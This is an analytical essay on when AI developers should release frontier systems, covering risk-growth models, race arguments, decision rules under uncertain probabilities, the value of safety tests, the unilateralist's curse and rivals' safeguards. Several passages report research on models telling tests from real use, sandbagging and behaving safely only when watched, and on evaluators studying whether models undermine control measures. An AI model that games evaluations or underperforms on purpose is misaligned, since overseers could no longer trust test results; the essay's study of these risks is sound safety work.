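With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a little more risk than 10 percent growth does, because wellbeing is already close to its limit. Longer lives can justify much more risk. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people who care about surviving will accept some risk of death now in return for a much lower risk later. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, because more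 future lives are at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same weighting can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because those future people would live longer too.

These cutoffs can easily mislead a developer deciding whether to release. In the illustrative example, total risk is 2.89 percent if the developer waits and 4.35 percent if it releases now. If a catastrophe meant extinction and AI brought only faster growth, both figures would be below Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 and above the cutoff for γ = 3. But falling below the γ = 2 cutoff doesn't show that the developer should release now, because Jones compares using the AI with not using it, while the developer can wait six months and get nearly all the same benefits at a lower risk. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until further work no longer reduces the risk, and that calculations like these apply only after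 that.

Applying Jones's method to the delay gives a clearer answer. Suppose, very generously, that one company's release would by itself raise the whole economy's growth to 10 percent a year. A six-month delay would then leave people about 5 percent poorer at any later date than they would have been without it. Releasing now would add 1.46 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is equivalent to losing 1.46 × 6, or about 8.8 percent, of consumption, so waiting is still better. Releasing now would be better only if it added less than about 0.8 points of risk.

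*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what share of consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up to remove the risk of extinction. The share is substantial even when the risk is almost negligible, and it rises when AI makes the economy grow faster, because people then have more to lose. In Jones's model, faster growth instead makes the planner accept more risk, because the growth comes only with the risk. A developer choosing between releasing now and releasing in six months is closer to the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)*, because the growth will probably come either way.

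*‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that extends Jones's model, considers whether society should pause before using the AI. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, its author found that a pause is best under some assumptions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an opposing argument that faster technological progress can reduce extinction risk by bringing forward the technology that makes AI safe. This argument would justify a developer's release if it speeds up safety research, but it doesn't show that any particular release does so.

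The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much more willing to take risks. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, who will all die eventually without a medical breakthrough, and compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a fatal condition. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But under many assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. An argument for fast development can therefore still support delaying release.

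### Staying at the frontier to influence others

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a late 2025 essay about leaving a grantmaking organisation to work for the company, Joe Carlsmith says that direct benefits such as better medicine and economic growth do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. Carlsmith believes that even people who care only about themselves would probably do better to wait a few years while researchers learn how to build it safely. The only justification Carlsmith considers viable is that somebody else would build it otherwise.

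Companies usually make a more hopeful version of this argument, in which a careful developer has to stay at the frontier to influence the others. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that a company with Anthropic's approach could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist.

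In the formula, this argument is mainly about the rival's risk. The rival would still release its system, but the system would be safer because the rival had copied some of the developer's practices. In the illustrative example, the early release would have to reduce the rival's risk from 4 percent to about 1.5 percent, which would take much more than greater interest in a practice.

The influence would also have to depend on releasing this system now. A company could do more good than harm overall and still release a particular system too early. Amodei and Carlsmith both make comparisons with a world without Anthropic, but these are about whether the company should exist. Carlsmith feels worse about the world without it, but says the comparison should also include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. The right comparison for a release decision is between the developer's influence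 if it releases now and its influence if it waits six months.

The difference may be small. Amodei says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for companies that are not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason to doubt the strategy, because a company that can set an example from second place has less need to lead. Leading also encourages rivals to race on capability as well as on safety. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate, so getting other companies to adopt them would not be worth the acceleration. In terms of the formula, Mowshowitz expects a smaller fall in the rival's risk than Amodei does, and a rise in q.

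Supporters can reasonably reply that the influence matters most later, when systems are more dangerous, but this argument makes almost any release easy to defend. Suppose the industry will face a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in a later period, in addition to the risks in the example. The early release lowers the total risk if the influence it preserves cuts that later risk to 8.6 percent. If the later risk is 50 percent, a cut to 49.2 percent is enough. The more dangerous a developer believes the future will be, the less influence it needs to claim to justify a release, and nobody could measure a change of less than one percentage point in such a risk.

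A developer can also repeat the argument at every release, accepting a little more risk each time to keep its influence for later, without ever using that influence. Ten releases like the one in the example would reduce the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 14 percent. Carlsmith is wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would seriously damage its business. Carlsmith also thinks the company may at some point have to drop out of the race on its own to do the right thing, and is not confident that it would.

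The argument is also convenient for the companies that make it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. That does not make Amodei wrong or insincere. But when a release would increase both a developer's profits and its influence, outsiders cannot tell from the release which reason mattered. Decisions that cost the company money are better evidence of its motives. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

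*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to work out the effects of Anthropic's 2024 release. It replaces the vague worry about "race dynamics" with more specific questions, such as where OpenAI would save the time if it brought its next model forward by three months. OpenAI might cut short its safety testing or its work with trial users, but probably not the training itself, since it would still want to beat Claude 3. It might also put more of its future staff and computing power into capabilities and less into safety.

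The author concludes that Claude 3 probably did not make OpenAI release any sooner, though it may have led OpenAI to invest less in alignment than it would have with a larger lead. However, Anthropic's position near the frontier seemed to encourage OpenAI to do more safety research and make more commitments. The author relies on intuition for most of these judgments and measures none of the effects. The best evidence of influence is that safety frameworks spread from one company to another, but even this is hard to interpret. The author believes the idea for these frameworks came from METR, which has no frontier models, so OpenAI might have adopted one without Anthropic's example.

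The author's questions would be more useful if a developer answered them before a release. The developer could write down which safety practice it expects the rival to adopt, by what date, and why the rival would not adopt it if the developer waited. It could also record how long the rival usually tests its models and when it expects the rival's next launch. If the rival then launched earlier than expected, tested for less time than usual and adopted nothing, the developer would have good reason to claim less influence over the rival next time.

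## Choosing when the safety risk cannot be given one number

The calculations so far treated each risk as a known number. A real developer may only be able to say that the chance that its system is unsafe is between 2 and 15 percent, and even its own experts may not agree on that range. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, and the rules can give different answers.

### Why a single figure is often unavailable

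Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the chances of very rare disasters. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they divided a catastrophic failure into smaller events, such as a loss of coolant or power, gave each a probability, and combined the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that this method assumes engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system could fail. They cannot do so for a general-purpose AI system, which works in open-ended settings and can make errors that look like correct answers. One adaptation of the nuclear method to AI therefore produces bands of risk instead of exact probabilities.

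The rate of rare events is hard to estimate from experience. If a system has completed n independent tasks without a disaster, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 uneventful test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one disaster in 3,300 uses. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

If a system fails at a dangerous task in a test, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions or tools. The system may even have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

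Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The experiment measured whether models can spot a test when asked, but not whether they act on that knowledge.

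A model that is cautious only when it detects a test will look safer in the results than it is. The error can also go the other way, because a model may misbehave in a simulation that it believes has no real consequences. Some signs that a model suspects a test aren't relevant to safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) gives examples in which a model merely wonders whether the user is checking its ability to follow formatting instructions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A developer therefore can't correct its test scores by subtracting a standard amount.

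More tests of the same kind won't remove this uncertainty. Economists call it an identification problem when uncertainty does not shrink as the sample grows. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the example of surveys that many people refuse to answer. Questioning more people at the same response rate reveals nothing about those who refuse. Similarly, another thousand tests that a system detects as tests reveal little about how it behaves when it does not detect one.

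### Expected value with a range of probabilities

The table below uses made-up numbers, in arbitrary units, for the net benefit to society of releasing a system now or waiting. Regret is how far an option's result falls short of the best result available in the same circumstances.

| | System is fairly safe | System is not safe | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 0.8 | −9 | −9 | 9.2 |
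| **Wait** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If p is the probability that the system is not safe, the expected value of releasing is 0.8 × (1 − p) − 9p, or 0.8 − 9.8p. This is more than the 0.2 from waiting if p is below 0.6 ÷ 9.8, or about 6.1 percent.

A developer that can only give a range for p may still get a clear answer. Releasing is better at every value from 1 to 5 percent, and waiting is better at every value from 10 to 30 percent. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes a choice as "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the range. But if the range is 2 to 15 percent, the expected value of releasing falls from 0.60 at the low end to −0.67 at the high end, and this test does not decide between the two choices. Taking the midpoint, 8.5 percent, would favour waiting, but that result depends on the upper limit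 chosen, since the midpoint of a range of 2 to 9 percent would favour release.

Sometimes a third option does well across the whole range. Suppose a release to vetted users would yield 0.6 if the system is fairly safe and −1 if it is not. This release would have the highest expected value for any p between about 2.4 and 25 percent, and at 2 percent it would be only slightly worse than a full release (0.57 against 0.60). The developer could therefore choose it without settling on one figure for p.

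*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) does something similar for cyberattacks. It models the choice between a public release and a "pre-release", in which defenders get a new system first and attackers stay one generation behind. The paper runs the model 150 times for each of several past upgrades, with different plausible inputs each time. A pre-release was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of runs, depending on the upgrade, and in 95 percent for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that the advice does not depend on one uncertain input, at least within the model. But the model is about attackers and defenders, so its results are little evidence about loss of control.

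People who plan for climate change and natural disasters often test their options across many possible futures in this way. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), whether such methods suit frontier AI is still largely untested.

### Maximin, minimax regret and ambiguity aversion

A developer that uses maximin picks the option with the best worst result. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed its general theory in papers such as *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) and a 1950 book. In the table, the worst result is −9 for releasing and 0.2 for waiting, so the developer waits. It would still wait if the chance of the system being unsafe were one in a billion, or if a safe release would yield 800 instead of 0.8.

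In *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a review of Wald's book, Savage (1951) criticised this pessimism and suggested minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the developer waits and the system is fairly safe, the regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it releases and the system is not safe, the regret is 0.2 + 9 = 9.2. Waiting has the smaller maximum regret, so the developer again waits.

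*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two rules agree only in special cases. If the worst result of releasing were −0.2 instead of −9, maximin would still favour waiting. But the largest regret from releasing would be 0.4, less than the 0.6 from waiting, so minimax regret would favour release. Economists who model climate policy use both rules, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes minimax regret as the less conservative.

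Both rules ignore probabilities, which wastes information if the developer has some idea of them. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proposes a rule for people with a range of probabilities. The developer calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

The rule can explain ambiguity aversion, a common preference that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this, because if red has less than a 50 percent chance, black has more. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions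 acts as if following the rule. One condition is that a person who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because mixing can reduce exposure to the unknown probabilities.

If the risk is estimated at 2 to 15 percent, the lowest expected value of a full release is −0.67, so a developer using this rule would not choose it. The developer would prefer the vetted release, whose lowest expected value is 0.36, to waiting. Without the vetted option, it would choose a full release only if the top of its risk range were below 6.1 percent.

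*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows that the rule reduces to ordinary expected value if the range contains only one probability, and becomes maximin if it contains every probability from 0 to 100 percent. So the choice of range can matter as much as the choice of rule, and whoever sets the top of the range may effectively decide whether the system is deployed.

No theorem shows which decision rule is best. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, reports near-universal agreement on only one principle, that people should reject an option if another is at least as good in every possible situation and better in some. This principle rules out neither option in the table, because releasing is better if the system is fairly safe and waiting is better if it is not.

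### Fixed risk ceilings

A regulator or developer can also set a maximum acceptable risk and forbid any release that exceeds it, however large the benefits. In aviation, for example, the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight-hours.

A risk ceiling is harder to get around than an expected-value calculation, because a developer cannot meet it by predicting larger benefits. But it can also rule out worthwhile releases. With a ceiling of 1 percent and a risk of 3 percent, the developer in the table would have to wait even though releasing has the higher expected value.

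Applying a ceiling still requires an estimate of the risk. If the estimate is a range of 0.2 to 3 percent, someone must decide whether the whole range has to be below the 1 percent ceiling or only the best guess. Requiring the whole range to be below the ceiling puts the burden of proof on the developer, who then has a reason to run better tests.

Most AI companies' frameworks, including OpenAI's, set no numerical ceiling on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI's framework zero on whether it states its risk tolerance as numerical probabilities and severities. OpenAI's thresholds instead rest on terms such as "meaningful risk". One advantage of capability thresholds is that testers can measure what a system can do more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. Jackson and colleagues point out that some treaties ban a technology outright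 instead of setting a tolerable level of risk, as those on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines do.

A ceiling can apply to the risk from each company's system or to the total risk from all of them. If ten companies each release a system with a 1 percent risk, and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 9.6 percent even though every company has stayed within a 1 percent ceiling. A ceiling on total risk would avoid this problem, but a careful company might then have to hold back because careless ones had already used up the allowed risk.

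### What a test is worth

A developer can try to reduce the uncertainty before choosing. The value of information is how much the expected result improves when the developer learns something before deciding.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its system is not safe. If it must decide now, it releases, with an expected value of 0.8 − 9.8 × 0.05 = 0.31. With a perfect test, it could release if the system is fairly safe and wait if it is not, for an expected value of 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The test is worth 0.77 − 0.31 = 0.46, more than half of the 0.8 gained by releasing a fairly safe system. Testing first may therefore be better than releasing immediately, even when the developer would be right to release without a test.

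Real tests are worth less than a perfect one. If a test catches 70 percent of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of fairly safe ones, its value falls to about 0.27. If it catches only 20 percent of unsafe systems because they often recognise the test and behave well, its value is less than 0.04.

A weak test can be worthless if no result would change the decision. A developer that initially estimates a 10 percent chance that its system is unsafe would wait if it had no test. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch at least 47 percent of unsafe systems for a pass to lower that estimate to about 6.1 percent, which is low enough that release could be justified.

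A rival's progress can reduce the value of testing further, because releasing the system after the test may bring less benefit than releasing it before. Suppose a rival launches a similar product during the test, so that releasing a fairly safe system adds 0.5 instead of 0.8. The perfect test is then worth about 0.18, and the test that catches 70 percent of unsafe systems is worth about 0.01. If the benefit falls below about 0.32, even the perfect test no longer justifies the delay. These figures count only benefits to society. A developer that also counts sales lost to the rival will value testing less than society does.

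The value of a test also depends on the decision rule, as *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains. Under maximin, even the perfect test in the example is worth nothing, because its worst result is that the system is not safe, and the developer then waits and gets 0.2, the same as waiting without a test. Under minimax regret, the perfect test is worth up to 0.6, because it removes the regret from holding back a fairly safe system. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with a range of 2 to 15 percent and only release or waiting as options, it is worth 0.51.

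Savage objected to maximin partly because someone using it might ignore even extensive information. Other economists have made a similar objection to minimax regret, but Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, finds that rule less vulnerable to it. In some cases no experiment has any value under maximin, but one can always design an experiment that someone using minimax regret would pay for. This makes maximin a poor guide for a developer deciding how much to spend on safety tests.

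### When waiting has the worse worst case

Waiting may be unsafe, contrary to the table's assumption, because a rival might release a more dangerous system in the meantime. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes, like the race model in the previous section, that holding back does not protect against a catastrophe caused by a rival. Waiting could also go badly without a rival, for instance if a few people used a powerful unreleased system to gain control over everyone else. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that, once this danger is included, delaying public access is probably harmful.

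Suppose the rival would release its own system only if the developer waited, and that this release would do society 12 units of harm. The worst result of waiting is now 0.2 − 12 = −11.8, compared with −9 for releasing, so maximin favours release. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret from waiting is 12.6. If the rival would release its system whatever the developer did, both rules would favour waiting again. The table shows the result for different sets of possibilities, all of which include a rival that never releases.

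| What else the developer thinks the rival might do | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Release only if the developer waits | Release | Release |
| Release whatever the developer does | Wait | Wait |
| Either of these | Wait | Release |
| Either of these, or release only if the developer does | Wait | Wait |

Neither the developer's own system nor any probability changes from row to row. A developer could reverse the answer just by adding a scenario to its list, even a far-fetched one. Dominitz and Manski argue that a decision-maker should use a realistic set of possibilities, without claiming knowledge it lacks or ignoring knowledge it has, but they admit that "realistic" is hard to define.

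Expected value avoids this problem because an unlikely scenario gets little weight, but the developer then has to estimate how likely it is. If there is a 10 percent chance that the developer's system is unsafe, releasing it is better only if the chance that this would prevent the rival's release is more than about 3.2 percent. As in the total-risk calculation, the developer needs evidence about how its own release would change the rival's behaviour, and the fact that the rival might release something terrible isn't evidence of that.

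### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer honestly applies a sensible rule, the group can still release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value to society and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but one positive estimate is enough for the action to happen. If each member has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of N members takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

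If an action would do one unit of net harm and the standard deviation of the error in judging it is also one unit, a single developer would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer goes ahead is about 50 percent with four developers and 58 percent with five. This model assumes that no developer is selfish or biased. If the most optimistic developer also expects to profit from the release, the problem is likely to be worse.

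*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may determine the outcome. The fit is not exact, because in the original model it makes no difference who acts, whereas AI companies have different systems with different safeguards. Companies that use similar tests can also miss the same dangers, so their errors may be related. If so, one company is less likely to be much more optimistic than the others, but agreement between them is also weaker evidence that a system is safe.

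Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of correction:

- **Share information.** Developers can compare evidence before deciding, although they may still disagree afterwards, and the evidence itself may be dangerous to share.
- **Demand a bigger expected benefit.** Each developer can ask what it would believe if all the others had judged the release to be a mistake. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 units above zero, and a member of a group of four only if it is at least 1 unit above.
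- **Defer to the group.** Developers can follow a majority vote, an existing institution, or their best guess at how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until they agreed on guidelines the following year.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the basic result applies only to people who naively follow their own judgment. A rational person would realise that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, which is a reason to doubt their own optimism. In the post's example, 15 people each have a 75 percent chance of judging correctly whether publishing a dangerous discovery would do good. If they all follow their own judgment, somebody will almost certainly publish even if doing so is harmful. If they reason strategically, each person who favours publication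 goes ahead only about 15 percent of the time. The post's formulas then give a 43 percent chance that somebody publishes a harmful discovery, and an 18 percent chance that nobody publishes a beneficial one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so pooling developers' judgments helps far more than having each developer reason carefully alone.

Other critics doubt that people should defer to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They add that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting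 too much deference to authority, but could still be dangerous where that deference has weakened.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse is more serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where there may be no later checks to catch a mistake. Armstrong names future AI as an example of all three. By contrast, a chemist who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. By this reasoning, a developer can rely more on its own judgment for a small release it can reverse than for an open-weight release it can never recall.

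A developer needs to know why its rivals have not released their systems before it can apply any of these corrections. If two rivals examined similar systems and judged them too dangerous, the developer in the first table should raise its 5 percent estimate, and an increase of just over one percentage point would be enough to favour waiting. But if the rivals are waiting only because their systems are unfinished, the developer can infer nothing about safety from the delay.

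## Testing the claim that a rival already poses the same risk

A rival may already have released a system about as capable as the developer's, with weaker safeguards. The developer can then argue that its own stronger safeguards protect nobody, because anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from the rival. This is a better argument than "somebody will release it anyway", because people can already use and test the rival's system. But it depends on facts about the rival that the developer often cannot check, and it works only for some kinds of harm.

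### The argument at its strongest

Suppose a free, downloadable model will write a certain kind of malicious software, and the developer's filter blocks the same request. An attacker whose request is blocked can download the other model instead. The filter then prevents no attacks but still costs the developer money, which might do more good if spent on alignment research.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The framework therefore recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well behind. It also notes that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

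Biosecurity researchers sometimes reason in a similar way. If several laboratories already work with a virus, researchers may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low, while work on a new pathogen would add new risks. Williams and colleagues give this example in their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. They criticise AI companies' use of the argument but agree that it is intuitively reasonable. They point out that frontier AI lacks the strict regulators that biosecurity research has.

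The argument covers only the abilities that both systems have, so a developer with a clearly more capable system cannot use it for abilities the rival's system lacks. If both models can write malicious software but only the developer's can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended networks, the rival's carelessness is no reason to relax the safeguards on finding weaknesses.

### How the baseline changes the answer

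Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a baseline, so it depends on which baseline the developer chooses. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack over the coming year would be 1 percent without modern AI, 4 percent with either the developer's system or the rival's alone, and 4.5 percent with both. The developer's system adds 3 percentage points of risk compared with a world without modern AI, but only half a point compared with a world that already has the rival's system.

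Williams and colleagues list several baselines that companies use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups them into "pre-AI" baselines, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. Its review of safety policies found that developers do not consistently specify which kind they mean.

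Marginal risk is worth measuring because absolute risk is very hard to estimate, while a developer can often tell whether one model helps an attacker more than another does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for harms that AI would create, such as a system escaping human control. It adds that companies should state the increase as an amount, not a proportion, because a 5 percent rise means far more additional deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

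The same paper leaves open whether the baseline should include the systems that competitors are expected to release. If it included them, companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected their rivals to do the same.

Marginal risk can be zero for every company while total risk is high. Suppose two companies' models would help the same attackers equally well, and either model alone creates a 4 percent risk. If one company withdrew its model, the attackers would use the other, so each company can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero. The total risk is still 4 percent, and it will fall only if both companies act. A developer can use marginal risk to see what it can achieve alone, but it needs the absolute and total risk to see whether the companies have a problem they should solve together.

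### What outsiders can learn about a rival's abilities

Williams and colleagues divide the argument into three claims: that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. The argument fails if any of the three is false. If a developer is 80 percent sure of each claim, and its judgments are independent, it should be only about 51 percent sure of the whole argument.

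The first claim is easiest to check for an open-weight model, which the developer can test freely. An outsider can buy access to a closed model and give it dangerous tasks, but the rival's safeguards will interfere with the tests. If the model fails to attack a test network, it may lack the ability, or a filter may have stopped it. If it succeeds, the tester learns that the model has the ability and that the safeguards failed at least once.

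Companies publish some of this information themselves, mostly in system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This is very strong evidence that Astra has a dangerous ability. But OpenAI also said that the model required stronger safeguards, so the announcement gives a competitor no reason to think that Astra's safeguards are weak.

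Independent testers are another source of evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside organisations have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined abilities such as carrying out long tasks alone, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems.

Public results may still be incomplete or exaggerated, and two companies' tests may not be comparable. A company can even be unsure about its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. But a developer that is unsure about a rival's model and assumes it has crossed a threshold may use that assumption to justify weaker safeguards on its own.

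### Why a rival's safeguards are harder to see

Some safeguards work only if attackers know little about them, so companies have good reason to keep the details secret. Others are not visible to users, so a customer who receives a dangerous answer cannot tell whether the company has recorded the exchange and will later close the account. Two companies may also get equally good results from different methods if, for instance, one removes dangerous material before training and the other trains its model to refuse. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work, which makes a reliable comparison with a rival's unlikely.

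Published documents give an incomplete picture of a rival's safeguards. In its November 2025 comparison of companies' safeguards, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Meta had not updated the system card for its Llama 4 Maverick model after making changes. The institute could find no public safety framework for three of the companies. A competitor can't conclude from these gaps alone that the companies' safeguards are weak, because a company may have safeguards it has not described.

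Competitors can learn more by cooperating. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic said the tests simulated high-stakes situations rather than ordinary use, and that no single research team could explore all the useful scenarios. Such tests are good evidence of how a model tends to behave under pressure, but weaker evidence about the protections around it, such as customer checks and account monitoring.

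### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 several companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and see its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a finished model are not enough because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it began much earlier in development.

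METR had already tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could therefore examine competitors that cannot examine one another. But the report assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would pursue goals of their own, so it did not settle whose filters best stop outside attackers.

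In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team will have employee-like access and publish its results. Anthropic said it cannot publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

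NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

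Outsiders need to know how far to trust an evaluator's report. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, proposes that evaluators should at minimum keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. Disclosing access matters a great deal for comparisons between companies. If an evaluator finds no weakness at one company after six weeks and several at another after six months, the second company does not necessarily have worse safeguards.

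Even excellent evaluators may not give a company the information it needs about a rival's safeguards. They have good reason not to publish exactly how to get past a company's filters, because that would help attackers. The information also goes out of date. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, but a company can change a filter in a day. METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could in principle tell one whether the other's safeguards are weaker without revealing how they work, if both companies agreed.

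For now the developer has to judge much of this itself, and it benefits commercially from some mistakes. If it overestimates the rival's abilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it gets an excuse to weaken its own. The opposite mistakes leave it with unnecessary safeguards, which cost money and annoy customers. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure can strengthen a company's existing biases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios about competitors applies, and will have to use its best judgment.

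### Whether misuse would stay level

The third claim would be uncertain even if the developer knew everything about the rival's model. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for total risk to stay the same after a developer lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival.

To exploit a rival's weaker safeguards, attackers must know that its model exists and can help them. A terrorist may try only the best-known chatbot and give up when it refuses. If a famous company lowers its safeguards to match an obscure rival's, it may give dangerous help to people who would never have found the rival's model.

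For the claim to hold, attackers must also be able to switch easily to the rival's model. Changing from one chatbot to another usually takes minutes, but running a large open-weight model requires suitable hardware and some skill. An attacker may also have already built tools around the developer's model.

The third condition, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely to hold, is that attackers gain nothing from combining the models. One model may be better at finding a weakness in a network and another at writing the code to exploit it. Even if the two have the same average ability, together they may enable an attack that neither could support alone.

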